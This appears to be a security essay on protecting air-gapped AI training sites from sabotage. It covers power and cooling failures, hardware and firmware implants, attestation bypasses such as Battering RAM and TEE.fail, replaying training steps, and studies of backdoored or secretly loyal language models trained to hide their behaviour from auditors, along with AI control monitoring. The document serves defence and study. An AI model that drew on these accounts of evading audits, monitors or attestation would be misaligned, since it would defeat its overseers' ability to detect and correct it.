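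*75% of Organizations’ Building Systems Affected by Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Security Magazine, 2025) reports that 75% of the organisations surveyed had at least one device with a flaw that attackers are known to have exploited somewhere. In 51%, some devices had flaws linked to ransomware and were also insecurely connected to the internet. One such device is enough for an organisation to be counted, and only 2% of the devices in the affected organisations had that combination of risks. The survey shows that the building technology AI developers buy is often insecure, though it provides little evidence of how carefully they run their buildings.

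Backup power has had similar problems. In March 2022, the security company Armis (2022) announced three flaws, called TLStorm, in APC's Smart-UPS units. It said that more than 20 million devices were exposed and that attackers could remotely take them over, disable them, or destroy them and the equipment attached to them. According to Industrial Cyber's *TLStorm vulnerabilities detected in APC Smart-UPS devices used across data centers*, owners control the affected models through a cloud connection. Smart-UPS units mostly protect a rack or a small server room, so the flaws are not evidence about the much larger systems behind a training cluster. But any UPS that reports to its maker's cloud service connects the building to the outside, even if every server there is isolated.

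The operator may not know about all such connections. For example, Reuters' sources said they had found radios in Chinese inverters and batteries. Schneier (2025) called the report "a weird story" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

If the cooling plant is connected to an outside network, a saboteur regains most of the capabilities that the air gap removes. They can break into the plant remotely, without an implant, then watch temperatures and power use, choose when to act, and try again after a mistake.

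Standards writers tend to treat the building separately from the computers. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment and leaves the technology that manages power and cooling to another project. At a workshop that July, NIST (2026) also held separate sessions on facilities and computing infrastructure. This separation is reasonable because the two need different expertise, as long as somebody examines how a failure in one would affect the other.

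The draft SL5 standard lists availability as one of its three objectives, but its specific physical controls deal with who may enter the protected rooms and what signals may leave them. Thiergart and colleagues require escorts for visiting technicians, but the escorts protect only those rooms, and transformers and cooling towers are usually elsewhere. However, under the draft, sites would still keep most of the controls in existing high-security rules, so they would not necessarily neglect backup power.

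### A battery fire and a cooling failure

Two accidents in late 2025 show how much a fault in supporting equipment can stop. On 26 September, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a data centre in Daejeon that runs much of the South Korean government's computing. *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (Talib, 2025) reports that the batteries stood 60 centimetres from working servers and that some were 11 years old. Contractors were moving them away as a precaution. Talib says the fire started in the basement, but officials said it started in the fifth-floor computer room, where 13 workers were replacing batteries (Asia Business Daily, *"436 Public Services Halted"… NIRS Fire Extinguished After 22 Hours*). The officials' account is probably more accurate.

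The fire destroyed 96 computer systems. Operators shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. About 85% of the stoppages in that count were therefore precautionary. The Korean news report *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (김, 2026) gives a final count of 709 systems. Full recovery took 95 days.

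State auditors published their findings a year later. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the original contractor had passed the job to another company, which passed it to two unlicensed firms. Their workers did not switch off the power to the battery rack. Staff at the data centre knew outside workers were coming but never checked their licences. Five months earlier, an official there had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. The auditors estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including costs to society. The centre's own estimate was 59.7 billion won.

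An isolated AI site could easily repeat both mistakes. Staff can cite secrecy to refuse inspectors, and long chains of subcontractors bring workers the site doesn't know into sensitive rooms. Such workers were careless in Daejeon, but the centre's checks would have let a saboteur in just as easily.

The second accident halted trading at CME Group, which runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Staff and contractors at its data centre in Aurora, Illinois, did not follow the standard procedures for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne, the building's owner, first told clients of a problem at 4:19 on the morning of 27 November.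 CME sent its email announcing the halt more than 16 hours later, at 8:41 that evening, local time, according to Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025).

The outage at the CME data center lasted over ten hours. Trillions of dollars of derivatives are traded through the site each day, but there seems to be no public total for losses from the outage. CyrusOne has since added backup cooling, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025).

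### Power swings during training

Training also puts an unusual strain on the power supply. In each step, the GPUs calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange gradients. They use much less power while they wait, so the whole cluster's demand rises and falls together:

*swing = number of GPUs × power per GPU × share by which it drops*

If each GPU, with its share of the server, uses one kilowatt and that power use halves, the change is about 3 megawatts for the 6,144 GPUs that trained Beam and 50 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that power use across its data centre could change by tens of megawatts at once, for example when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint or a whole job started or stopped, and that this stretched the limits of the grid.

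Repeated swings in power demand wear batteries and power electronics, and can strain a generator's shaft if their rhythm matches one of its natural vibrations. A site that generates its own electricity is more exposed because it has no large grid to absorb the swings. Operators smooth demand by storing energy in batteries or capacitors, or by running pointless calculations on waiting GPUs.

These countermeasures rely on controllers and software that could themselves fail or be tampered with. There seems to be no public test or recorded case of sabotage using training's power swings. It is more certain that the swings provide cover for sabotage, since engineers who find a worn-out power unit at a training site can attribute the wear to them.

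Power readings can also reveal information. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the design of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone. Even without such skill, someone watching a site's electricity demand could probably tell when a large run was in progress.

### Gladstone's $20,000 attack

An April 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security, claims that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for over six months. The Harrises toured the site in November 2024 with former special forces and intelligence staff. One of the former soldiers estimated the cost of destroying a key component. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security replied, "A year? Six months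 at least."

The attack would be physical and involve no implant or tampered firmware, so an air gap would make no difference to it. The evidence is two people's untested professional judgement about one building. The published report redacts the component and the method, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from checking the figures. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive version of the attack. If other operators have since made those changes, the original cost estimate no longer applies.

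The estimated length of the outage is plausible because many important components are on back-order for years. A $2 billion site that loses its value evenly over four years loses $500 million in an idle year, 25,000 times the quoted price of the attack. That price is less plausible than the outage estimate because it leaves out the cost of getting people and equipment to the site, and the risk of retaliation if the victim traces the attack.

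American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024. The survey records opinions and doesn't measure how often anyone attempts an attack.

### Chinese-made transformers

The Gladstone report also says that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese transformers. For the second, stronger claim, it links to CBN News' *'A Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, which relies on Joe Weiss, a control-systems engineer. In 2020, Weiss wrote that a US utility running acceptance tests on a large Chinese transformer had found electronics in it that did not belong there.

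A US federal power agency diverted a 500,000-pound Chinese transformer worth nearly $3 million from a Colorado substation to Sandia National Laboratories, as VICE's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer* reports. No findings from Sandia seem to be public.

Conway, Lee and Shearer (2020) assessed Weiss's claim for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7*. They gave it a credibility score of 0, which on their scale means "cannot be determined" rather than false. Weiss named no source, and he said the device could cause an "Aurora" event, although the public research on Aurora concerns damage to rotating machines such as generators. They noted that unexpected parts can also be cheap counterfeits.

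They gave three reasons why a state would avoid sabotage built in before delivery. Attackers make mistakes and need remote access to correct them. If the sabotage were discovered, the country would lose its export trade and the influence that comes with it. The device also needs a trigger, but a timer might go off at a useless moment, and communicating with the outside could reveal the device. These objections apply especially to an isolated AI site, though a state in an urgent race might accept the loss of trade.

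Alrich (2021) pointed out that the power agency ordered the change of destination in June 2019, while the factory was still building the transformer, so nobody could have found anything in it at the substation. Weiss then said there had been two transformers, and that engineers had found the electronics in an earlier one, installed in August 2019. If so, the discovery came after the order to divert the other transformer and can't have been the reason for it.

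SecurityInfoWatch's *The U.S. electric industry is not responding to cyber-vulnerable Chinese equipment* objects that SANS treated the matter as a network problem, although network monitoring could not detect such hardware. Mabee, in *Chinese Transformer Threat Now Confirmed*, quotes Latham Saddler, a former National Security Council official, who said in 2021 that the laboratory had found hardware that let somebody in China switch the transformer off. Saddler's statement, which came after SANS's assessment, is the best evidence that Chinese transformers have contained back doors, but it is one former official's word, with no device or test results for others to examine. Mabee also cites a US intelligence assessment that Chinese grid equipment creates "cyber vulnerability risks", but it does not report that anyone has found a back door. The claim is therefore possible but unproven, and Gladstone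 was wrong to call it known.

Dependence on Chinese parts is a problem even if none of them has been tampered with. xAI's Colossus supercomputer uses Chinese-made electrical transformers, according to Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports Gladstone's prediction that China would quietly delay replacement parts if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Such delays would lengthen outages from any cause and would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary shortage.

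China has other ways to reach the power supply. In testimony to a US commission, Miller (2025) described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that prepares for possible disruptive attacks by using the administrative tools already on its victims' computers. A state that can get into a power company this way has less reason to hide hardware in a transformer.

Replacing every Chinese part would take years. *Electrotech Moneyball*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper, argues that components differ in risk and warns that treating the whole supply chain as one emergency would paralyse construction. For an AI site, this suggests replacing the electronics first. A transformer, for example, is mostly iron, copper and oil, and a buyer may be able to get its monitoring and control units from another supplier.

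### Stopping a run and altering its results

Accidents have shown that power and cooling failures can halt computers and destroy them. There is much less evidence that such failures could change a model unnoticed.

Chen and Oswald showed that lowering a processor's voltage can produce wrong answers, but they adjusted the supply right beside the chip. Power from the building passes through several more stages of conversion, each of which keeps its output within narrow limits or shuts down. A disturbance at the substation is therefore much more likely to turn a server off than to make it miscalculate. A power cut could corrupt a checkpoint while the server is saving it, but the incomplete file would fail a hash check, and the operator would go back to the previous checkpoint.

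Heat is a slightly more plausible means of sabotage. It ages circuits, and many of ByteDance's faulty GPUs began to miscalculate only after about a year of use, so running a site slightly too warm for months might produce more faulty GPUs. But the faulty GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined were no hotter than healthy ones, and apparently no one has published a test of whether a building's cooling affects how often a training cluster makes silent errors. Even if it does, the errors would occur on whichever chips happened to be weak, so a saboteur could not use them to give a model a chosen behaviour. Conway and colleagues similarly write that disabling a controller at an industrial site is easy but causing one particular physical result is "incredibly difficult".

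Slowing a run is much more realistic. Meta's GPUs lost 1 to 2% of their speed in the midday heat. A 2% slowdown throughout a run as long as Beam's would waste about ten and a half hours, roughly as much as the outage in Aurora, and would be far less likely to prompt an investigation.

### Getting back to work

How much a physical failure matters depends mostly on how long the site takes to recover:

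| Event | Time lost | Compared with Beam's 21.9-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling failure in Aurora | Over 10 hours | 2% of a run |
| Full recovery after the Daejeon fire | 95 days | 4.3 runs |
| Gladstone's estimate for a key component | 6 to 12 months | 8 to 17 runs |

Checkpoints save the training done so far, but a fire could destroy every one on the site, so at least one recent copy has to be kept elsewhere. The Daejeon data centre fire destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files for good because the system holding them, alone among the 96 that burned, had no backup. The extra copy of the weights could also be stolen, so the building that holds it needs the same protection as the first.

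The other 95 destroyed systems had backups, but recovery still took months because backups can't be used without working machines. Only 4.3% of the centre's servers had a standby, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The government plans disaster recovery for 97 major systems by 2028 and is preparing replacement facilities before it closes the site in 2030, as the Korean report *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (한, 2026) describes. An AI developer could hardly keep a second large cluster idle, but it could arrange in advance to move an important training run to another secure site, replacing less important work there.

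Spare parts are cheap compared with an idle site. Suppose a $2 billion site has a 1% chance each year of losing a transformer it can't run without, and would wait a year for a new one. If an idle year costs $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year, more than the price of the transformer that went to Sandia. A spare of the same make could contain the same flaw or implant, so one from a different manufacturer is safer if it fits.

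Manual controls let staff run pumps and valves when the automatic system has failed or they no longer trust it. Staff also need gauges that don't depend on that system, since an early version of Stuxnet showed operators recorded readings in place of live ones. Liquid-cooled racks may overheat before staff can react. Cut-outs wired directly to a temperature sensor, with no software in between, can shut the racks down in time, and staff can then restart the plant by hand.

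Operators can also extend the air gap to the building by putting the power and cooling controls on networks with no outside connection and no link to the servers, but technicians with laptops then have to visit more often. Some sites instead use a one-way link, which sends readings out to the maintenance company and physically can't carry commands back. The company can still warn of a failing pump, but anyone who breaks into its systems can track the site's power use. Separate controllers for each group of chillers would keep one fault from stopping them all.

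## How well implants can be found or contained

Separate controllers and manual valves limit what a saboteur can do to the building, but do nothing about an implant in a chip or its firmware. An operator can look for one by examining the chip, checking its firmware, repeating some of its calculations on other hardware, or testing the finished model. Researchers have tried all of these methods, though mostly on equipment much smaller than a training cluster.

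### Chips under the microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reports the most useful public trial of chip inspection. The team compared four chips with their design files to find altered cells, the small standard blocks of circuitry that make up a chip's logic. A finished chip is hard to alter, so Moos, who had designed the chips, changed the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each chip then differed from its file in ten random places. His colleagues, who did not know where the differences were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to check every cell against the file.

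| Manufacturing generation | Cells checked | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of photography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

A person could check all 517 false alarms by eye, and dust or debris explained 161 of them. The three misses matter more because they were all on the chip with the smallest features, and features on current GPUs are much smaller.

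Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same photographs with a better method and found all 40 changes. But they pointed out that a skilled attacker would not choose cells at random. Among the cells available to designers of the 28-nanometre chip, they found five pairs that look identical in the photographs but do different things. In a design they did not manufacture, swapping two such cells made a small processor treat every program as fully trusted. Less noisy photographs of the same kind would not reveal the swap, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as features shrink.

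The remedy is to bar the lookalike cells from the design, which increased the area of the 28-nanometre chip by only 0.013%. However, only the chip's designer can do this, so a developer who buys GPUs has to ask for it years ahead. Careful design also doesn't remove every weakness. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to harden 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers, but even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable flaws.

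Large chips also take a long time to inspect. Photographing less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. A large GPU chip covers about 800 square millimetres, so at that speed one microscope would need more than three years to photograph one. The inspector also needs the design files, which GPU makers do not give to customers, and the process destroys the chip.

An operator can therefore inspect only a sample. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a formula for random checks that applies equally well to chips:

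*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>*

Here *p* is the share of chips that carry an implant and *k* is the number examined. The size of the whole order hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with a correction for samples that large, the sum comes out as follows:

| Accelerators with an implant | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
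|---|---|
| 1,000 | 298 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

If an accelerator costs $30,000, finding one of ten implants this way would mean destroying about $780 million worth of hardware, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the implant. Sampling makes sense only against an attacker who altered a large share of the chips, for example at the factory. If the attacker altered the design itself, every chip would match its design file and inspectors would find nothing by comparing them.

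An air gap makes little difference to inspection. It may help slightly, because a site that does not return failed parts to the manufacturer has a steady supply of chips to take apart, although failed chips are not a random sample.

### What attestation proves

Attestation is far cheaper than dissection, and an operator can apply it to every accelerator. It depends on measured boot, in which each program that runs at startup takes a hash of the next one before handing over control. The chip adds each hash to a running record:

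*new record = hash of (old record + hash of the next program)*

Secure Boot blocks unsigned firmware, whereas measured boot only records what ran so that another machine can check it later. Changing any program in the boot chain changes the final record.

The chain of verification has to start with something that nobody can rewrite, a small piece of circuitry known as a hardware root of trust. A prominent example is Caliptra, an open design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed for companies to build into their own processors and accelerators. Outside experts can check the design for mistakes, but a buyer can't easily confirm that the factory built it faithfully. Because the circuit is small, inspecting it under a microscope might take days rather than years, and would at least show whether the part that the other checks depend on is genuine.

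GPU attestation typically works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each GPU a unique secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. At startup, the root of trust checks the firmware's signature and records its measurements.
3. A program on another machine, the verifier, sends the GPU a random number, so that an old reply will not work.
4. The GPU signs the number together with its measurements.
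5. The verifier checks the signature, makes sure that the manufacturer has not withdrawn the certificate, and compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.
6. If everything matches, the verifier releases the key that unlocks the model or the data.

Comparing a GPU's firmware measurements with an approved list should expose firmware that somebody replaced in a warehouse. It would not expose an implant that a dishonest engineer added before the manufacturer signed the firmware, because the measurements would match the list. An altered chip could also report the expected values. The signature check may also be flawed, as it was on the Supermicro BMCs that accepted Binarly's altered firmware.

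The protection also depends on parts that the GPU maker does not control. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checks rely on a protected area of the host processor, so a weakness in an Intel or AMD chip can undermine them. They add that commercial vendors do not intend their products to resist physical attacks. They describe Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require a trusted host processor, as a promising alternative.

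In autumn 2025, two academic teams demonstrated attacks that fall under that exclusion, each using a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory modules. Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven in Belgium and British universities, used one that cost about $50. The device behaved normally during startup and then redirected memory requests. On Intel processors, the team could read and alter data in protected memory. On AMD processors, it could plant a backdoor in a protected virtual machine without attestation revealing it.

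TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere, worked on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The device only observed memory traffic, but because the processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, the researchers could use the repetitions to recover secret keys, including those that sign attestations. With such a key, they could forge attestations for a machine that had no protection. They extended the attack to NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on the host processor's attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their protections do not cover physical attacks.

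For an isolated cluster, these devices are best thought of as hardware implants that someone could fit before delivery or during a repair. An air gap does not block them. They are easier to see than an altered chip, and an inspector who opened the server and knew its normal layout would have a fair chance of noticing one. Neither team attacked the high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the GPU.

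Manufacturers publish lists of approved firmware and withdrawn certificates online, so an air-gapped site has to run its own attestation verifier and carry the lists in. If a certificate is withdrawn the day after a delivery, the verifier keeps accepting it until the next one. But an isolated site knows exactly which machines it owns, so it can limit the verifier to a fixed list of its own chips. An attacker would then need a key stolen from one of those chips, whereas a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor would accept a key stolen from one anywhere in the world.

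### Repeating the calculation

Replay repeats training steps on other machines to test what the original hardware did, whatever firmware it was running. ByteDance used it to trace faults after something had gone wrong. An operator worried about implants would instead replay a random share of all steps, so that the check doesn't depend on noticing a problem first.

Suppose that the operator replays 1% of the steps, chosen at random, and that an implant altered 300. Each altered step has a 99% chance of not being replayed, so the chance that all of them are missed is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. This leaves the operator about a 95% chance of catching at least one, however long the run is. If the implant altered only 30 steps, the chance falls to 26%, and for a single altered step it is 1%. Random replay therefore works well against slow, continuous degradation but poorly against a single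 well-chosen change.

This calculation assumes that the operator can start a replay from any step, which requires a copy of the weights at that point. If the operator could replay only whole intervals between checkpoints 250 steps apart, like Reflection's, and the 300 altered steps fell within two intervals, replaying 1% of the intervals would catch the implant about 2% of the time. More frequent checkpoints would help, but saving a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every five steps for 100,000 steps would take 154 petabytes. The operator could instead pick the steps in secret beforehand and save only those checkpoints, though an implant in the storage system might detect the extra copies and not tamper with those steps.

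Replay also needs arithmetic that gives the same answer twice. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that nobody can check a training run by training another model, because two honest runs that start from different random weights produce different, equally valid models. But rerunning a few steps from a known starting point should give the same result, apart from rounding.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) removed the rounding differences as well. It reproduced all 2,100 training steps it tested, to the last bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Making the steps reproducible slowed them by 9 to 11% and hardly changed the models' accuracy. The test covered only fine-tuning, which is much smaller than training a leading model from scratch, and *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in heavily optimised training. More encouragingly, ByteDance's engineers made large runs repeatable with almost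 no loss of speed, but they compared machines of the same type, and a search for implants may need different types.

#### The need for a second supplier

Machines used to check the cluster's work may contain the same implant if they come from the same supplier. Uncompromised machines from another supplier round numbers differently, so their results can differ from the cluster's even without tampering. Researchers have tried three ways around this rounding problem.

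One approach is to make different chips round numbers the same way. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reproduced training runs between every pair of three types of GPU. Small details caused problems. Given the same starting value, five types of GPU produced identical lists of up to 40,960 random numbers, but an older model diverged when the list reached 40,961. All these GPUs came from NVIDIA, so the result does not show that the method works across manufacturers.

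Software can also imitate a GPU's rounding on a different type of processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* argues that this is slow but practical, because random checks need few samples. The paper covers models in use. To check training, the software would also have to imitate the backward pass and the exchange of gradients between thousands of GPUs, all in the right order.

The third approach accepts small differences. *OVIG* compares gradients and allows for the normal variation between unaltered machines, and *SciCheck* allows a set tolerance when checking short stretches of a run. An attacker could try to stay within the tolerance, but a tight limit might still catch a harmful implant, because rounding errors over a few steps are normally much smaller than the steady 1% shift that could matter over a long run. Nobody seems to have tested this against deliberately altered hardware.

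Replay makes it much cheaper to use a second supplier's accelerators to check the first's. Checking 1% of a run like Beam's would take roughly 61 GPUs' worth of computing for the length of the run, compared with 6,144 for the training itself. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic, but it does not require a second make of accelerator to check the first.

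Machines from different brands can contain parts from the same factory. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips for NVIDIA, AMD and Google, and three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. An implant added at one of those factories could be in both sets of machines being compared. When two machines produce different results, the operator knows only that one of them is wrong, and needs a third machine or a software emulator to determine which.

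An air gap makes replay easier in one respect, because an isolated site can keep an exact record of the code and data that entered. But it rules out sending the work to an outside checker, because the weights would have to leave the site too. The checking machines therefore have to be inside, and they could also contain implants, since they arrive by the same route as the other hardware.

### Auditing the finished model

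Replay can't find a backdoor that came from poisoned text, because a model trained on the same text with uncompromised hardware learns the same backdoor. A developer has to examine the trained model to find that kind of backdoor, or to catch what the other checks missed.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a large programme on detecting backdoors in AI models in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights was quick and worked best on small models. Working backwards to find an input that triggers the backdoor took much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models, and the report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge.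 The programme found no reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model. It also found that ordinary models pick up accidental shortcuts that act like triggers, so finding a working trigger does not prove that anyone planted it.

Detection of simple backdoors in language models has since improved. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works because backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, then tests which fragments behave like triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

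Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all thirteen about 5% of the time. This uncertainty is less serious because the developer can test the suspected triggers that the scanner produces. The scanner's reliance on memorised text is a bigger problem for finding implants, because a device that planted a backdoor by altering weights or gradients, without any poisoned text, might leave nothing for the scanner to recover.

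*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes training a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never sees the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so it does not learn that behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference for eight backdoored models. The top ten places scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. However, the prompts deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A developer of the most advanced models would also have to use a less capable public model for the copy, and might see large differences unrelated to tampering.

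Hidden behaviour without a fixed trigger is harder to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden tendencies, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The best tool had a second AI model write many varied text openings for the tested model to continue. With this tool, the agent's success rate reached 87% on some models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but there were only modest gains on models trained on example conversations. Since all 56 models were hiding something, the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

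In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models that encouraged extreme acts to benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared about 70% of the time in conversations that met the conditions for it. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never found the behaviour, even when they knew what triggered it.

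| Test | Success rate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 88% of models | The trigger produces a fixed response |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | 35.5% of audits | Ten guesses allowed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of audits | Ten guesses allowed |
| Lamerton and Roger, politician unknown | 0% of responses | Five questioning methods |
| Lamerton and Roger, politician known | 0 to 17% of responses | Varies by method and model |

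The rates are not directly comparable, but the audits did better when the hidden behaviour was simpler and more rigid. This is mildly reassuring about implants, since hardware errors would more plausibly produce a simple backdoor than a subtle loyalty.

Access to the training data helps a great deal in finding tampering. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had access to neither, failed. Lamerton and Roger found that an AI monitor could pick out their poisoned examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data. But the monitor checks the data before training, so it would miss anything that a tampered storage device added after that check.

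Larger tests are on the way. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, for measuring whether a defence can recover the trigger. Some of the models also had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak, which could give a developer a reason to look more closely.

#### Containing what the audit missed

Banerjee and Aarne recommend planning for audits to fail. In AI control, the developer assumes that a model may be compromised and monitors it to catch and block harmful behaviour as it happens. Banerjee and Aarne consider AI control underdeveloped, along with infrastructure security and the auditing of data and models.

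Early results on detecting backdoored models are good but narrow. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple detectors, reading a model's internal activity, distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly without knowing the trigger. Researchers had planted the backdoors in those models, and a backdoor planted by other means might produce different internal activity. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a detector that compares a model's answers with normal ones, but it tested only one backdoored model.

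If the detector monitoring a cluster from inside runs on the same GPUs as the model, altered firmware could interfere with both. Running the detector on the second supplier's machines would be safer.

An air gap helps contain a bad model by limiting what it can reach. It also stops an outside attacker from typing in a trigger or seeing how the audits are going. But the best auditing tools use other AI models, and many of the strongest models belong to rival companies that don't release the weights. An isolated site can't use those models over the internet, so it has to audit with its own models or ones it can bring in.

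### What isolation costs and gains the defender

Late firmware fixes are the most obvious drawback of an air gap, but losing the vendor's help may matter as much. A manufacturer can collect error reports from thousands of connected customers and recognise a pattern that no single customer would see, whereas the operators of an isolated site see only its own failures. They can copy error logs onto a disk and send them out, but somebody has to review the logs first because they reveal what the cluster is doing and could carry hidden data. An implant would most likely look like an ordinary failed GPU, and the operators might decide that such a failure isn't worth the effort.

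Warnings from other victims also reach air-gapped clusters late. If another company finds an altered network card, the operator of a connected cluster can search for the same firmware the same day. The operator of an air-gapped cluster has to hear of it through someone outside, bring in the details and run the search with its own staff.

Isolation also helps the defender, because the system changes rarely and for known reasons. If a site updates its firmware four times a year, the measurements from its machines should change only on those four planned occasions, and any other change needs an explanation. An extra change is easier to miss on a cluster that is updated every week. Network traffic is also simpler, since no machine has a reason to contact an outside address. A single attempt is therefore suspicious, although an implant built for an isolated site would probably never make one.

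The SL5 draft would make some of this routine. It restricts which code may run near the weights and calls for continuous attestation, with logs that reveal any tampering. These measures are possible on a connected cluster but are easier to maintain on a smaller, more stable system. They are only as reliable as the machines that hold the logs, which should not share firmware with the machines they monitor.

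Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to record which version of a detector screened each batch of imported data, so that they can rescreen it when detectors improve. The same practice would suit firmware. Everything that enters an isolated site has to pass through a few controlled points, where the operator can keep a copy of each file and a list of the machines that received it. The operator could then search this archive the day a discovery like fast16 became public and identify which training runs to distrust.
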